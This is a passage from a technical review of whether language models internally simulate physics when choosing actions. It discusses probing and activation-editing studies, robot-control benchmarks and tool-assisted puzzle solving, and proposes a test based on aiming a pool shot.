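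*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares the neurons that six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, use for 46 tasks, including physical ones. The researchers found the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with ones from an altered version of the problem. Doing this to neurons from one physical task lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0%, but lowered accuracy on tasks in other areas, such as arithmetic and language, by only 4.1%.

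The physical questions were qualitative, for example whether a calm lake or ploughed earth reflects more sunlight. They required no calculation, so the separation doesn't show which neurons a model would use to find an aim angle. It is therefore not clear evidence for a physics engine inside the network over formulas, which would need the neurons for arithmetic.

### Probing a model that chooses an action

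In the spring study, Qwen3-14B continued a series in which past positions determined the next one, and it had no action to choose. In pool, what happens next depends on a stroke the model has not yet chosen, so a simulation would have to represent the results of strokes it might reject.

Researchers could probe for such results at the token just before the first digit of the angle. The cue ball's final position would be a better target than the direction in which the object ball leaves. The ghost-ball method starts from the line between the object ball and the pocket, so a model that used only this formula would also represent that direction, but it wouldn't need the cue ball's final position. A probe on the hidden states would have to predict this position more accurately than an equally flexible probe given the layout and the model's chosen angle and speed. To look for rejected strokes,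 researchers would repeat the comparison with the outcomes of other plausible shots on the same table.

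## Whether the model uses these quantities to compare actions

If a probe could read the results of rejected strokes from a model's hidden states, this would suggest that the network had worked those results out. It still wouldn't show that they affected the choice. Suppose a model returned −2.06° for the worked pool shot. Researchers could discover three different things about it:

- Its hidden states contain the distance between the balls. This makes the distance readable.
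- They contain the object ball's path for an aim of −2.06°, and also for −1.5° and −2.5°. The network has computed outcomes for candidate actions.
- When the researchers change one of those paths inside the network, the aim changes. The predicted outcome drives the choice.

Each of these findings can hold without the one after it.

### Editing the board in Othello

The clearest case of a network using information that a probe can read comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a straight line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on games recorded as lists of random legal moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move.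 According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), over 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

The original researchers trained 64 small non-linear probes, one per square, to tell whether the square was black, white or empty. They then changed the hidden states to encode a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. The predictions would have stayed the same if the probes could read the board but the network didn't use it.

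*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simple weighted sum can also read the board if it classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn and encodes the discs this way. Adding a vector that switches a disc's owner changes the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited a single layer, and could read the board even in a network with only one layer. A pool-playing model might similarly encode the object ball's direction relative to the pocket, so a probe for its direction on the table could miss it.

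*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises parts of this evidence but supports the same conclusion by another method. Vafa and colleagues found errors in reconstructed boards, which shows that the encoded board needn't be complete.

The Othello experiments show that a network can use an encoded state, but not that it compares actions. Othello-GPT predicts which moves are legal, not which are good. A legal move must flip at least one disc, so the network has to work out something about each possible move, but it can do this by checking lines on the current board without representing the resulting board.

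### Why physics is harder to edit

An Othello square has three possible states, and a researcher can write down any board exactly. But positions and speeds are continuous, and small differences in them can decide whether two objects touch. If an extra ball lies 5.8 cm from the object ball's path, the shot is unaffected, but at 5.6 cm the object ball clips it. Changing an encoded position by two millimetres could therefore ruin the shot or have no effect.

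Chandra and colleagues add that Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, which favored tracking the board. A general language model's training has not favored tracking a moving ball to a comparable degree. It is also harder in physics to determine what should happen after an edit, because someone has to simulate the altered scene, while the rules of Othello immediately give the legal moves for any board.

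The puzzle environment Interphyre can save a running simulation and continue it in several branches. The simulation is deterministic, so two branches develop identically unless the researcher changes one. The saved state includes every position, speed and contact, and how long each contact has lasted, which decides success in many puzzles. Researchers can branch the simulation at an event, such as two objects touching, even if it happens at different times in different variants.

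Chandra and colleagues demonstrate this on two variants of the Catapult puzzle, in which a red ball drops on a lever and throws a green ball towards a basket. A search program had already found a working placement for each. In variant 8, the green ball bounces off a black ball, the deflector, into the basket, while in variant 5 it flies straight in. They saved each scene when the red ball hit the lever, let it run for 30 steps, by which point the green ball was in the air, and then made one change.

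| Change | Variant 8 (bounce) | Variant 5 (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | success | success |
| Remove the deflector | failure | success |
| Shrink the red ball | success | failure |

The same change can therefore matter for one solution and be irrelevant for another.

### Probing for altered outcomes

Chandra and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden states of the language model Qwen3-8B to predict such altered outcomes. The probes did better than chance on three levels, but only when the researchers accounted for which strategy the known solution used. The researchers give no accuracies, so "better than chance" could mean 55% or 95%. They call the study preliminary and do not seem to have published a fuller account.

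Analyzing the strategies together can hide information in the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state contains a number s, which is +1 for a bounce and −1 for a direct flight, and a number f, which is +1 or −1 depending on the layout. If the outcome depends only on s × f, and all four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum of s and f explains none of the variation in outcomes, even though f predicts the outcome perfectly within each strategy.

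But the strategy can also reveal the answer without any hidden states, because anyone who knows that the green ball has to bounce off the deflector can predict what removing the deflector will do. If the removal ruins 90% of the solutions that use the deflector, always answering "failure" is right for 90% of them, so a probe has to beat 90%, not 50%, to show that the hidden states add anything. Chandra and colleagues don't specify what they count as chance.

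Giving the probe the strategy is still reasonable in principle, because predicting the effect of removing an object requires knowing the action. A physics engine also needs the action as an input. Internò and colleagues argue that apparent failures to encode physics often come from how researchers measure it, and mixing opposite effects would be one such measurement problem. The comparison is fair if a second probe that receives the strategy and the scene's coordinates, but no hidden states, does worse than the first.

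A bigger limitation is that the strategies came from the search program, not the model. Qwen3-8B may never have considered either of them. So even high accuracy would show only that its hidden states contain information about how a given solution would turn out. Researchers could next test whether the hidden states reveal which strategy the model is about to use.

### What a robot's movements will do

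*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that does choose continuous actions. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning a language model trained further to output robot motions. It receives images and an instruction and returns eight movements at a time. Earlier probing studies had looked for an object's current position. Jeong and colleagues asked whether hidden states also predict where the object will be after a given sequence of movements.

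The robot's task was to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. In a simulator, the researchers collected 788 states from 50 layouts, and at 404 of them they tried 32 different movement sequences, nearly 13,000 runs in all. Their probe has the form

position afterwards = position now + change caused by the movements

and receives the hidden state and the movement sequence. In one version, a sequence has the same effect in every state. In the other, the probe multiplies features of the movements by entries of the hidden state, so the effect can vary. The table gives R² on new episodes.

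| Quantity | Position now | Change, same effect everywhere | Change, effect depends on state | Position afterwards, movements ignored | Position afterwards, movements included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| White mug, x | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Yellow mug, height | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Yellow mug, x | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

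Predictions improved for every mug coordinate when the effect was allowed to depend on the state, and more flexible non-linear probes added at most 0.03. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode how an action will affect the objects.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the probe does part of the calculation. Raising the gripper by 5 cm raises a mug by 5 cm only if the gripper is holding it. If the hidden state records whether the gripper is holding the mug, the probe can multiply that value by the upward movement to predict the mug's new height. The network need not have predicted the result of any of the 32 sequences. Jeong and colleagues also proved that a representation with this linear structure can exist, but their proof relies on a series expansion for smoothly changing systems, and colliding balls change direction abruptly.

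### Steering the robot

The researchers next changed the hidden states to see what the robot did. They used the probe to calculate which change would lead to movements that raise a chosen quantity, such as a mug's height. This calculation goes through the model's action head, the final part of the network, which turns hidden states into movements. They tested seven quantities in 20 states each, and a stronger change consistently raised the quantity in 138 of the 140 cases.

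The white mug's height differed by 12.9 mm between a strong downward change and a strong upward change. The best direction according to the simulator also gave a difference of 12.9 mm. The probe's own direction, used without the action head, gave only 2.1 mm, and the direction that encodes the mug's current height moved it 2.2 mm the wrong way. So the direction along which a quantity can be read can differ from the one that the network's actions depend on.

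The researchers also applied the change every time the robot planned its next eight movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was normally 11.8 cm from the white mug. Steering it towards the mug reduced this distance to 9 cm, and steering it away increased the distance to 20 cm. When they steered it towards the yellow mug, the gripper got about 3 cm closer to that mug but still headed for the white one first.

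These effects on continuous actions are real, but they don't show that the model chooses actions by comparing outcomes. The action head turns hidden states smoothly into movements, so anyone who can calculate how the movements affect the mug can work backwards to find a change in the hidden states that raises the mug. This method would work equally well on a model that maps inputs directly to actions without predicting anything.

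Jeong and colleagues also built an artificial example in which predicted outcomes do affect the choice. A simple vehicle has 671 possible movement sequences, and the chance of choosing a sequence u is proportional to

usual chance of u × exp(α × sideways position after u)

If one sequence ends 0.2 units farther to the side than another, setting α to 4 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.2. Raising α from 0 to 4 and then 8 moved the average final position from 0 to 0.134 and then 0.255. OpenVLA-OFT has no such list of options to compare, so if it compares outcomes at all, it would have to do so in earlier layers.

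### Readable but bypassed

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found that language models can hold relevant information in a place where it has no effect. They used hidden Markov models, systems that move randomly between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called the belief.

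Researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, long sequences of symbols and trained probes to read the correct belief. For each of 1,024 pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs, they inserted information from one sequence while the model processed the other. They did this in three ways: replacing the whole hidden state, replacing only its main directions of variation, or making the smallest change that caused the probe to read the other belief.

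In later layers, all three interventions shifted the prediction as expected. In the first three layers, they failed in a system with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, although the probe could already read the belief well. Even replacing the whole hidden state there didn't work. The early interventions probably failed because later layers gather the information again from earlier symbols, which were left unchanged. In a weaker model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could also read the belief, but the interventions failed completely.

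Whether a model uses a quantity can also depend on the problem. Dai and colleagues could easily read a simpler statistic, which symbol usually follows the current one, in both of the systems they compared. Replacing it changed the predictions only in the system where the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state. By analogy, a model might use the ghost-ball formula for easy shots and predict outcomes only for shots with strong throw, so an experiment on one kind of shot wouldn't show how the model handles the other.

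A prediction based on the last few symbols was the quantity with the strongest effect across both systems. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best answer from a short window instead of updating a belief step by step. A model could take the same kind of shortcut in physics by predicting the end result from the layout without following the motion.

### The effect of training

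Liao and Cao link whether a network uses a quantity to what it learns to output. Their pendulum network made almost no use of energy when predicting the next state, although a probe could read the energy from its hidden states. They then trained a new output on the same hidden states to predict the highest point of the swing. When they replaced the energy value in the hidden states, the new output followed the replacement closely, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.01 for the next-state output. This result is partly built in, since the energy determines the highest point, but it shows that the energy value is usable.

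Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve, but only some of them relied on it. When the shortcut stopped working, the networks that used the quantity had an accuracy of 100%, while those that took the shortcut had an accuracy of 14%. Replacing the quantity showed which networks relied on it, which the probe's score could not do. These results suggest that a language model trained to copy good aim angles might do well on familiar tables without using any outcome it can represent.

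### Values and physical laws in language models

Some evidence suggests that language models contain estimates of how good an action is and that these estimates affect their choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024), Llama 3 70B played a game in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice never earned a reward but determined which rewards the second could earn, so to play well, the model had to judge the first choice by what it led to.

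Over 30 rounds, the model often learned the best sequence. Its choices fitted a learning rule that keeps a value for each action and updates it using the prediction error, the difference between the expected and the actual result. The researchers found features in the hidden states that correlated with these values and errors. Setting one error-related feature to zero made the model play worse. However, the model learned the values from rewards reported in its prompt and did not have to predict any motion. The researchers also did not intervene directly on the values.

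*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* concerns physical laws but not actions. Buehler compared the hidden states of the model gemma-4-E4B-it before and after a controlled change to a problem. For 39 of 40 laws, the difference correctly indicated whether the effect was direct or inverse, while controls based on wording were near chance. Interventions moved the answer towards or away from the physically correct one in all 12 matched cases. The laws were easier to detect in these differences than in single hidden states, which suggests that a test on pool should compare hidden states for pairs of tables that differ in one detail. Choosing a shot would require the size of the effect as well as its direction.

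### An edit that launches a different future

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited a predicted motion and checked the result against a simulator. Their network predicts the motion of two balls in a closed arena and is not a language model. It has a hidden state of 192 numbers, and its training data included pairs of trajectories that differed in a single velocity.

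They worked out how the hidden state should change if one ball had a different velocity, made that change once, and let the network continue for 12 steps without new observations. They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. Two met the success criteria both in runs with contacts and in runs without, while the third met them only in runs with contacts. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits to the wrong ball produced the intended motion.

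The predicted motion was also close enough to the simulator's after the intended edit to a ball's position, but it was close enough after a random edit or no edit too. The position changes were small, so the test was too lenient to show that the intended edit had any effect.

### The decisive test for a pool shot

Nobody appears to have run a similar test on a language model that chooses a shot. Researchers would need a model that often pots balls without writing anything before answering, since otherwise there would be no successful choice to explain. They would name the ball and the pocket, fix the speed, and ask the model for the angle to a hundredth of a degree.

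They would first train a probe to estimate the direction in which the object ball leaves, given an aim and the hidden state just before the first digit. For each table, a physics engine would simulate the shot with the model's own aim and with several others, such as 0.2° to either side, a change that shifts the object ball's direction by about 4°. As before, the probe would have to beat one that receives only the aim and the coordinates.

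The ghost-ball formula also uses the direction to the pocket, so the probe has to be trained on shots in which the object ball goes elsewhere, such as misses.

The next step is the edit. If the probe estimates the direction for a given aim as w · h + b, the smallest change to the hidden state h that raises the estimate by Δ is

change in h = Δ × w / |w|²

In the worked example, the pocket lies at 36.9° from the object ball. Suppose the researchers raise the predicted directions for all nearby aims by 10°. The network would then predict that the usual aim of −2.06° sends the ball at 46.9° and misses by about 13 cm. A network that chooses by predicted outcome should compensate by picking an aim that actually sends the ball 10° lower. Ghost-ball geometry gives this aim as −1.56°.

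If the edit instead changed the pocket direction that a formula takes as input, the formula will aim the ball at 46.9° and return −2.49°. This shifts the aim in the opposite direction, so the sign of the shift distinguishes the two explanations.

| How the network sets the aim | Aim after the edit |
|---|---|
| It compares predicted outcomes with the pocket | about −1.56° |
| It uses a formula, and the edit changed the pocket direction | about −2.49° |
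| It contains a prediction but doesn't use it | −2.06°, apart from noise |
| The edit disrupts the network in general | scattered, and random edits do the same |

The size of the shift should also depend on the distance between the balls. If they are half a metre apart instead of a metre, the same edit should move the aim from −4.32° to −3.30°, about twice as far as before. An edit that only raised the output number would move the aim by a similar amount at both distances. This check matters because the robot study shows that one can steer an action without changing any prediction the network uses.

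The researchers would also need to edit the path of a ball that plays no part in the shot, which should not change the aim. They should start with large edits, because a 2° edit should shift the aim by only about 0.1°, which could be indistinguishable from the model's ordinary variation. If they edited the prediction for just one aim, the model might switch to another, so they would have to look for sudden changes in aim as well as gradual shifts.

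If the aim doesn't move, the edit may have missed something. Liao and Cao found that networks can store several copies of a quantity, so after one copy is changed, the others can still determine the aim. The researchers should therefore also replace the whole hidden state with one from another table. If this doesn't move the aim towards the other table's angle, they are editing at the wrong layer or token. If it does, but edits to the predicted path fail at every layer, the network probably doesn't rely on the prediction that the probe decodes.

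A shift of the right size and sign would be strong evidence of internal simulation in the broad sense, but the network might still predict the result in a single step. To test for stepwise simulation, researchers could edit the cue ball's predicted position just before contact. Moving it one millimetre sideways should turn the object ball's predicted path by about 1.3°, and the aim should change to compensate. A network that predicts the final result directly from the layout and the aim would have no such intermediate position to edit.

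## Acting with feedback, code and physics engines

The cleanest test for internal simulation needs a model that answers immediately, but most systems that act well in the physical world write out their reasoning, run programs, call physics engines or make several attempts. Each of these can supply a prediction that the network would otherwise have to compute in its hidden states, so a successful action is weaker evidence of internal simulation.

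### Where the prediction can happen

A model can write a simulation into its chain of thought by noting a ball's position, its speed and where it will be a moment later. The network can then compute each step from the one before, so a correct result suggests that it can do single updates. It doesn't show that the network could simulate the whole shot without writing the steps down, or even that it used the written values. Researchers could test whether it used them by changing one. Suppose the model has written that the ball meets the cushion 62 cm from the corner, and they change the number to 72 cm. If the final angle stays the same, the model didn't use that number to find it.

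A program takes over more of the computation. The model writes the rule for one step, and an interpreter repeats it as often as necessary. A short program can quickly test 3,600 aim angles, far too many for one forward pass. A good shot found this way shows that the model can express the relevant physics precisely, although the network may not have predicted the outcome of any shot.

When a physics engine predicts the outcomes of actions, the language model doesn't have to supply the physical laws. *APEX* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used an engine to simulate every action on a short list, then gave GPT-4o a description of each outcome, from which it chose an action. Internal simulation would select actions the same way, but with the forward model inside the network. In a separate test on the motion of several objects, GPT-4o alone gave no fully correct answers, while the version with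 the engine was right 97% of the time. This improvement reflects the engine's accuracy at predicting motion rather than GPT-4o's.

The model still has to run useful experiments. In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues gave seven models 105 mechanics scenes in a simulator. The models had to apply forces, let time pass and inspect the results before answering. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. The researchers attribute the failures to answering too early, exploring inefficiently and using the simulator's results inconsistently, rather than to conceptual gaps.

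Finally, a model can act in the world, see what happens and try again. This makes up for a very poor forward model. Suppose a player misses a pocket by 10 cm, replays the same shot, and corrects the aim by a fraction r of the change it needs. If the miss is roughly proportional to the error in aim, then

miss after k corrections = (1 − r)ᵏ × first miss

A player who first misses by 10 cm and always corrects by half the right amount will next miss by 5 cm, then be off by 2.5 cm, which is close enough to go in. Any correction in the right direction and less than twice the right size reduces the error. A player can therefore succeed eventually without an accurate simulation, and a rule of thumb such as "aim a little further left" may be enough.

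### Advice, reasoning and feedback in Interphyre

Chandra and colleagues measured how much outside help Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed on Catapult and Pass the Parcel, the two Interphyre levels they consider hardest. Without help, it had solved neither level in a single placement. They let it practise on 56 variants of each level, while a language model condensed the attempts into short notes about what worked and what went wrong. They then froze the notes and tested Claude on 50 new variants per level. The table gives the average success rate over both levels.

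| Help during the test | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Notes | 19% |
| Notes and longer reasoning | 45% |
| Notes and news of whether each attempt succeeded | 90% |
| Notes and full simulation tools | 91% |

The notes contain rules of thumb, and one for Catapult is to drop the red ball on the right half of the lever, at x = 0.3, from a height of −0.5. According to the same rule, changing the height by 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. A model can follow such a rule without predicting anything, and the 19% result shows that written advice alone is sometimes enough.

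The rise to 45% is more relevant to simulation, because the model received no new information about the scene, only more room to reason. It may have used the notes to work out a landing point in writing, then adjusted the placement. That would be a crude forward model, but one built in text from earlier experiments. In the earlier test of another frontier model, long reasoning without notes achieved nothing on Catapult.

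Extra attempts could explain most of the rise to 90%. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 91% of the time. Even at 19% per attempt, eleven attempts would reach 90%, and the model had up to 25 turns per variant. So the result doesn't show that the model learned much from its misses. The full tools, which also reveal how the objects moved, added only one percentage point, although there was little room for improvement.

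Feedback without notes helped far less. With the tools alone, the model solved 11% of Catapult variants and 20% of Pass the Parcel variants. The notes also reduced the average number of turns the model needed. On Catapult it fell from 23.1 to 12.5, and on Pass the Parcel it went down from 18.7 to 5.8.

The content of the notes mattered more than their length. On an easier level, Two Body Problem, the model solved 50% of variants with that level's notes but only 9.3% with notes of similar length from another level. Some of the knowledge also carried over between puzzles. Notes that a language model compiled from three easier levels raised success on Catapult from 11% to 44%, without any practice on Catapult.

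### Finding a drop height by bisection

The Catapult variant that earlier showed how sensitive the throw is to the drop height also shows how the model uses its notes and the engine together. The green ball has to land at x = 3.50. The model followed its notes and started from a height of −0.5, but a trace, which is a trial run in the engine, showed the ball landing at 4.78, 1.28 units too far.

According to the notes, a higher drop shortens the throw, so the model raised the height to 0. The green ball then landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. In the notes, such a large jump marks a region where small changes in height have large effects, and the recommended next step is to try the midpoint between the last two placements. The model therefore tried −0.25. The ball landed at 3.29, only 0.21 units from the target, and the model submitted this placement successfully on its sixth iteration.

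This method, called bisection, halves the range of possible heights with each trial and requires knowing only whether the throw was too long or too short. The engine computed the landing points, while the notes supplied the starting height, the direction of the correction and the advice to halve the range. The network had to compare the landing points with the target and find a midpoint, and neither task requires simulating a lever.

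Before the second trial, the model had seen only one miss. If the landing point changes steadily between heights of −0.5 and −0.25, the right height was about −0.29, so the model needed to raise the ball by about 0.21. It raised the ball by 0.5, more than twice as much, and the miss grew from 1.28 units to 4.42. The model could have made a better estimate from the notes, which gave a shift of 1.5 to 2 units per 0.25 of height. At that rate, correcting a miss of 1.28 units takes a change of 0.16 to 0.21. But the same note also suggests moving towards 0 after an overshoot, and the model may simply have moved the ball all the way to 0.

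Bisection can also fail if the landing point jumps past the target instead of moving through it. According to the notes, the landing point can jump when the height changes by only 0.01.

### Estimating friction and mass

A physics engine needs values for quantities such as friction, which a still picture doesn't show. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate them. In its main task, a pusher hits a tray of bottles and glasses. The model receives the objects' paths and writes a program with guesses for their friction, inertia, stiffness and damping. An engine runs the program, and the model is given the distance between the simulated and real paths before it guesses again, up to 30 times. The engine then predicts which objects will stay upright on a differently arranged tray.

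When the researchers supplied the correct arrangement, these predictions scored between 77.3% and 79.8%, depending on the language model. CMA-ES, a standard search method that uses no knowledge of physics, scored 75.8%, and random parameter values scored 50.8%. The advantage over CMA-ES is within the margins of error. In a test with real boxes weighing about 18 g, the language model o1 estimated 12 g, while CMA-ES estimated less than 1 g. This suggests that language models can supply plausible values, but the engine still computes how the objects move. GPT-4o scored only 32.1% when it judged the outcome directly from images.

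### Anthropic's robotics study

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broad comparison of ways to connect language models to robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested several generations of Claude and models from other companies on simple balancing problems, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm. They used four kinds of control:

- **Direct control:** the model chooses every low-level action, such as the torque on each joint.
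- **Written controllers:** the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into actions and runs without further help.
- **Trained controllers:** the model sets up the training of a small neural network, which learns by trial and error.
- **Pretrained policies:** a separate network handles the movements, and the language model steers or corrects it.

When the models directly controlled the balancing tasks and the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated each command. The legged robots need about 83 commands per second, and the models could produce fewer than one every two seconds, so without the pause the models would have failed simply because they were too slow. The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, which stays upright by itself.

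The pause removes the time pressure, but the model still receives the result of each action before choosing the next. As with the pole on a cart, a rule that maps the current angle and its rate of change to a force can be enough to keep the system balanced. Balancing is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts what will happen. A controller the model writes as code is even weaker evidence, because the model doesn't choose any actions once the program is running.

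Many training texts discuss pendulums, so the researchers also invented TwinFlipper, a game no model could have seen before. The model controls pinball flippers and tries to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. The motion is chaotic, and controlled bounces keep the ball up much longer than the obvious strategy of hitting it hard. All models did poorly when they controlled the flippers directly. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller for the game, although its other results on the game were weak.

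Newer Claude models outperformed older ones mainly on later attempts. In TwinFlipper and the pendulum task, first attempts were similar across generations, with the older Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 very slightly ahead. After seeing how their attempts failed, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved much more than the older models. Claude Mythos Preview was a partial exception because it made many good first attempts at the pendulum task. Longer reasoning had little effect on most results in the study, and it made the newer models worse on the balancing problems.

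Legged robots were harder to control. Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by setting the torques directly but couldn't make it stand up. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even with a written or trained controller.

The arm tests used kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The model commanded the gripper's movement and received pictures and force readings after each step, but no object coordinates. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview achieving the highest rate (11 successes in 200 trials). Newer models often reached or touched the right object before they failed.

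Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers added a cursor that showed which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was. The cursor gives no information about how objects move, so many of the earlier failures must have come from misjudging where things were rather than from a lack of physical prediction.

The language models succeeded far more often when paired with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, than under direct control. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On the 40 standard tasks, however, every pairing did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, so the language models often changed or replaced good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, some pairings succeeded, and the one with Mythos Preview did best.

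In the test most like a pool shot, the model had to walk a robot through an L-shaped hallway. It received a map but no camera, and had to choose the entire sequence of commands in advance. Most models struggled at first but improved after practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands instead of how to plan.

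### Robot results from autumn 2026

Newer models and better interfaces have since produced much higher scores. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks with a two-armed robot, in the real world and in a matching simulation. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and four other models on office tasks, which they did by moving a simulated robot that operates a keyboard and mouse. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, software built at Apple through which a general AI model controls a robot.

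| Study | What the model produces | What the surrounding software provides | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | target positions for the grippers and how far to open them | three camera views and a controller for the arms, with a collision-checking planner in simulation; no depth or force readings | real robot: 80.0%, 47.6% and 0% on three levels of difficulty |
| Ma and colleagues | one to eight small movements at a time, without running code | two camera views, force readings and calculation of joint angles; physics pauses while the model thinks | GPT-6 Astra: 23 of 40 tasks with a probe, 28 with robot hands |
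| Bagherieh and colleagues | Python code that commands a timed path for the gripper | cameras, depth, a 3D model of the objects, previews and motion checks; simulation pauses while the model thinks | 85.6% in simulation with Gemini 4 Argon, 104 of 108 real trials with Claude Opus 5.5 |

Both Yu and colleagues and Bagherieh and colleagues call their tests "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no demonstrations or practice on the task. Within a trial, it could look at the scene after each movement and correct its mistakes, whereas "zero-shot" in Interphyre means that the model gets a single placement.

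The three levels in Yu and colleagues' benchmark differ in the contact they require. The easiest tasks involve holding and placing an object. The next level adds control of force, as in wiping a whiteboard. The hardest level requires the robot to release and renew its grip while maintaining the right forces, as in unscrewing a bottle cap. GPT-6 Astra failed all 24 trials at the hardest level across both settings. Each task had only three trials per setting, so the scores for single tasks are uncertain.

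The failures don't closely match how hard the physics is to simulate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all six trials at pouring loose marbles into a cup, although predicting the path of each marble would be very difficult. A good pour requires only tilting the cup gradually in the right place. The model failed all six trials at hanging a hat, an easy-level task that depends on gripping the hat without blocking its opening.

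Ma and colleagues separated knowledge of a task from physical execution by giving models the same 40 tasks with ordinary software control. GPT-6 Astra completed 39 of them this way. With the robot, its most common failure was an intended key press that the keyboard didn't register. Across all models, the probe touched nothing in 84% of such misses. In other cases it touched the key but didn't push far enough, for example 1.4 mm when the key needed 2 mm. A model could make these position errors whether or not it can simulate moving objects.

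Feedback didn't always correct the five models. Of their 304 failed runs, 239 used up all 100 steps. In 166 of those, the model failed at least three times in a row at the same target.

AMP1's interface gives the model much more help. Before moving the robot, the model can measure objects in code and preview the gripper's path, and the software rejects motions the arm can't perform. The preview shows where the arm will go, but not how objects will respond when it pushes them. AMP1 also provides no ready-made routines for grasping or pushing, so the model has to choose each contact itself.

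Both the model and the interface affect the results. On the same simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded 82.8% of the time with Opus 5.5 but only 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5. Astranomy is a system that disables code and asks for one small step at a time. On 30 of the tasks, with both systems using Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded in 25.3% of trials and AMP1 in 84.7%. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

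Some of the reasoning in AMP1 contains explicit predictions. In one real trial, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model wrote that pushing the bowl off the edge would drop it onto the plate. It slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl, which landed on the plate. The model used this prediction to choose its action, but the prediction was qualitative and written in the text. General knowledge that unsupported objects fall would be enough to make it.

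Most of these scenes also stay still until the robot moves something, so the model has time to think. On the real robot, it averaged 211 seconds thinking and 69 seconds moving per successful trial. All four failures in the real trials involved objects moving out of the robot's control. In two, cubes fell outside the plate during pouring, and in the other two, a bowl rolled off the table. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but predicting before acting matters most for this kind of motion.

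Practice also helped on a harder set of two-armed tasks, where letting the model keep notes and code from earlier attempts raised success from 26.4% to 84.1%. Some of what it learned was not about physics. In a mahjong task, for example, it learned from a failed attempt that it had to stand a tile the right way up, a scoring requirement missing from its instructions.

### Two ways to read the results

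Language models may have no usable internal simulator and succeed because programs, physics engines and repeated attempts supply the predictions. Or they may have a rough simulator and use feedback to correct its errors.

Catapult is the best evidence here that a usable internal simulator is missing, at least for chains of collisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a physics engine and up to 25 turns, but without notes it solved only 11% of the variants. A rough internal simulator that got the direction and approximate size of each correction right should have led it to the target more often. The sudden jumps in the landing point weaken this argument, since near them even a good correction can make the miss worse.

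The improvement of newer Claude models on later attempts suggests the same conclusion, because a better simulator should also have improved their first attempts. But a first attempt can fail for lack of information. A player who has never used a pair of flippers doesn't know how hard they strike, and even an accurate simulator would give the wrong answer without that value. The later gains could come from estimating such values, as the language model does in Cherian and colleagues' system, or from abandoning strategies that failed.

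The robot results don't clearly favour either explanation. Many failures came from misjudging positions, which would cause failures even with a good simulator. Moving slowly and looking again accounted for many of the successes, and that works with a rough simulator or with none.

The size of the correction on the second attempt would be more informative than the final success rate. After one miss, a model with a rough simulator should correct by about the right amount, and that amount should vary between scenes as needed. A model without a simulator might know which direction to correct in but would have to guess how far. The difference fades by the third attempt, because a model can then fit a straight line through the first two results and estimate the next value without knowing any physics.

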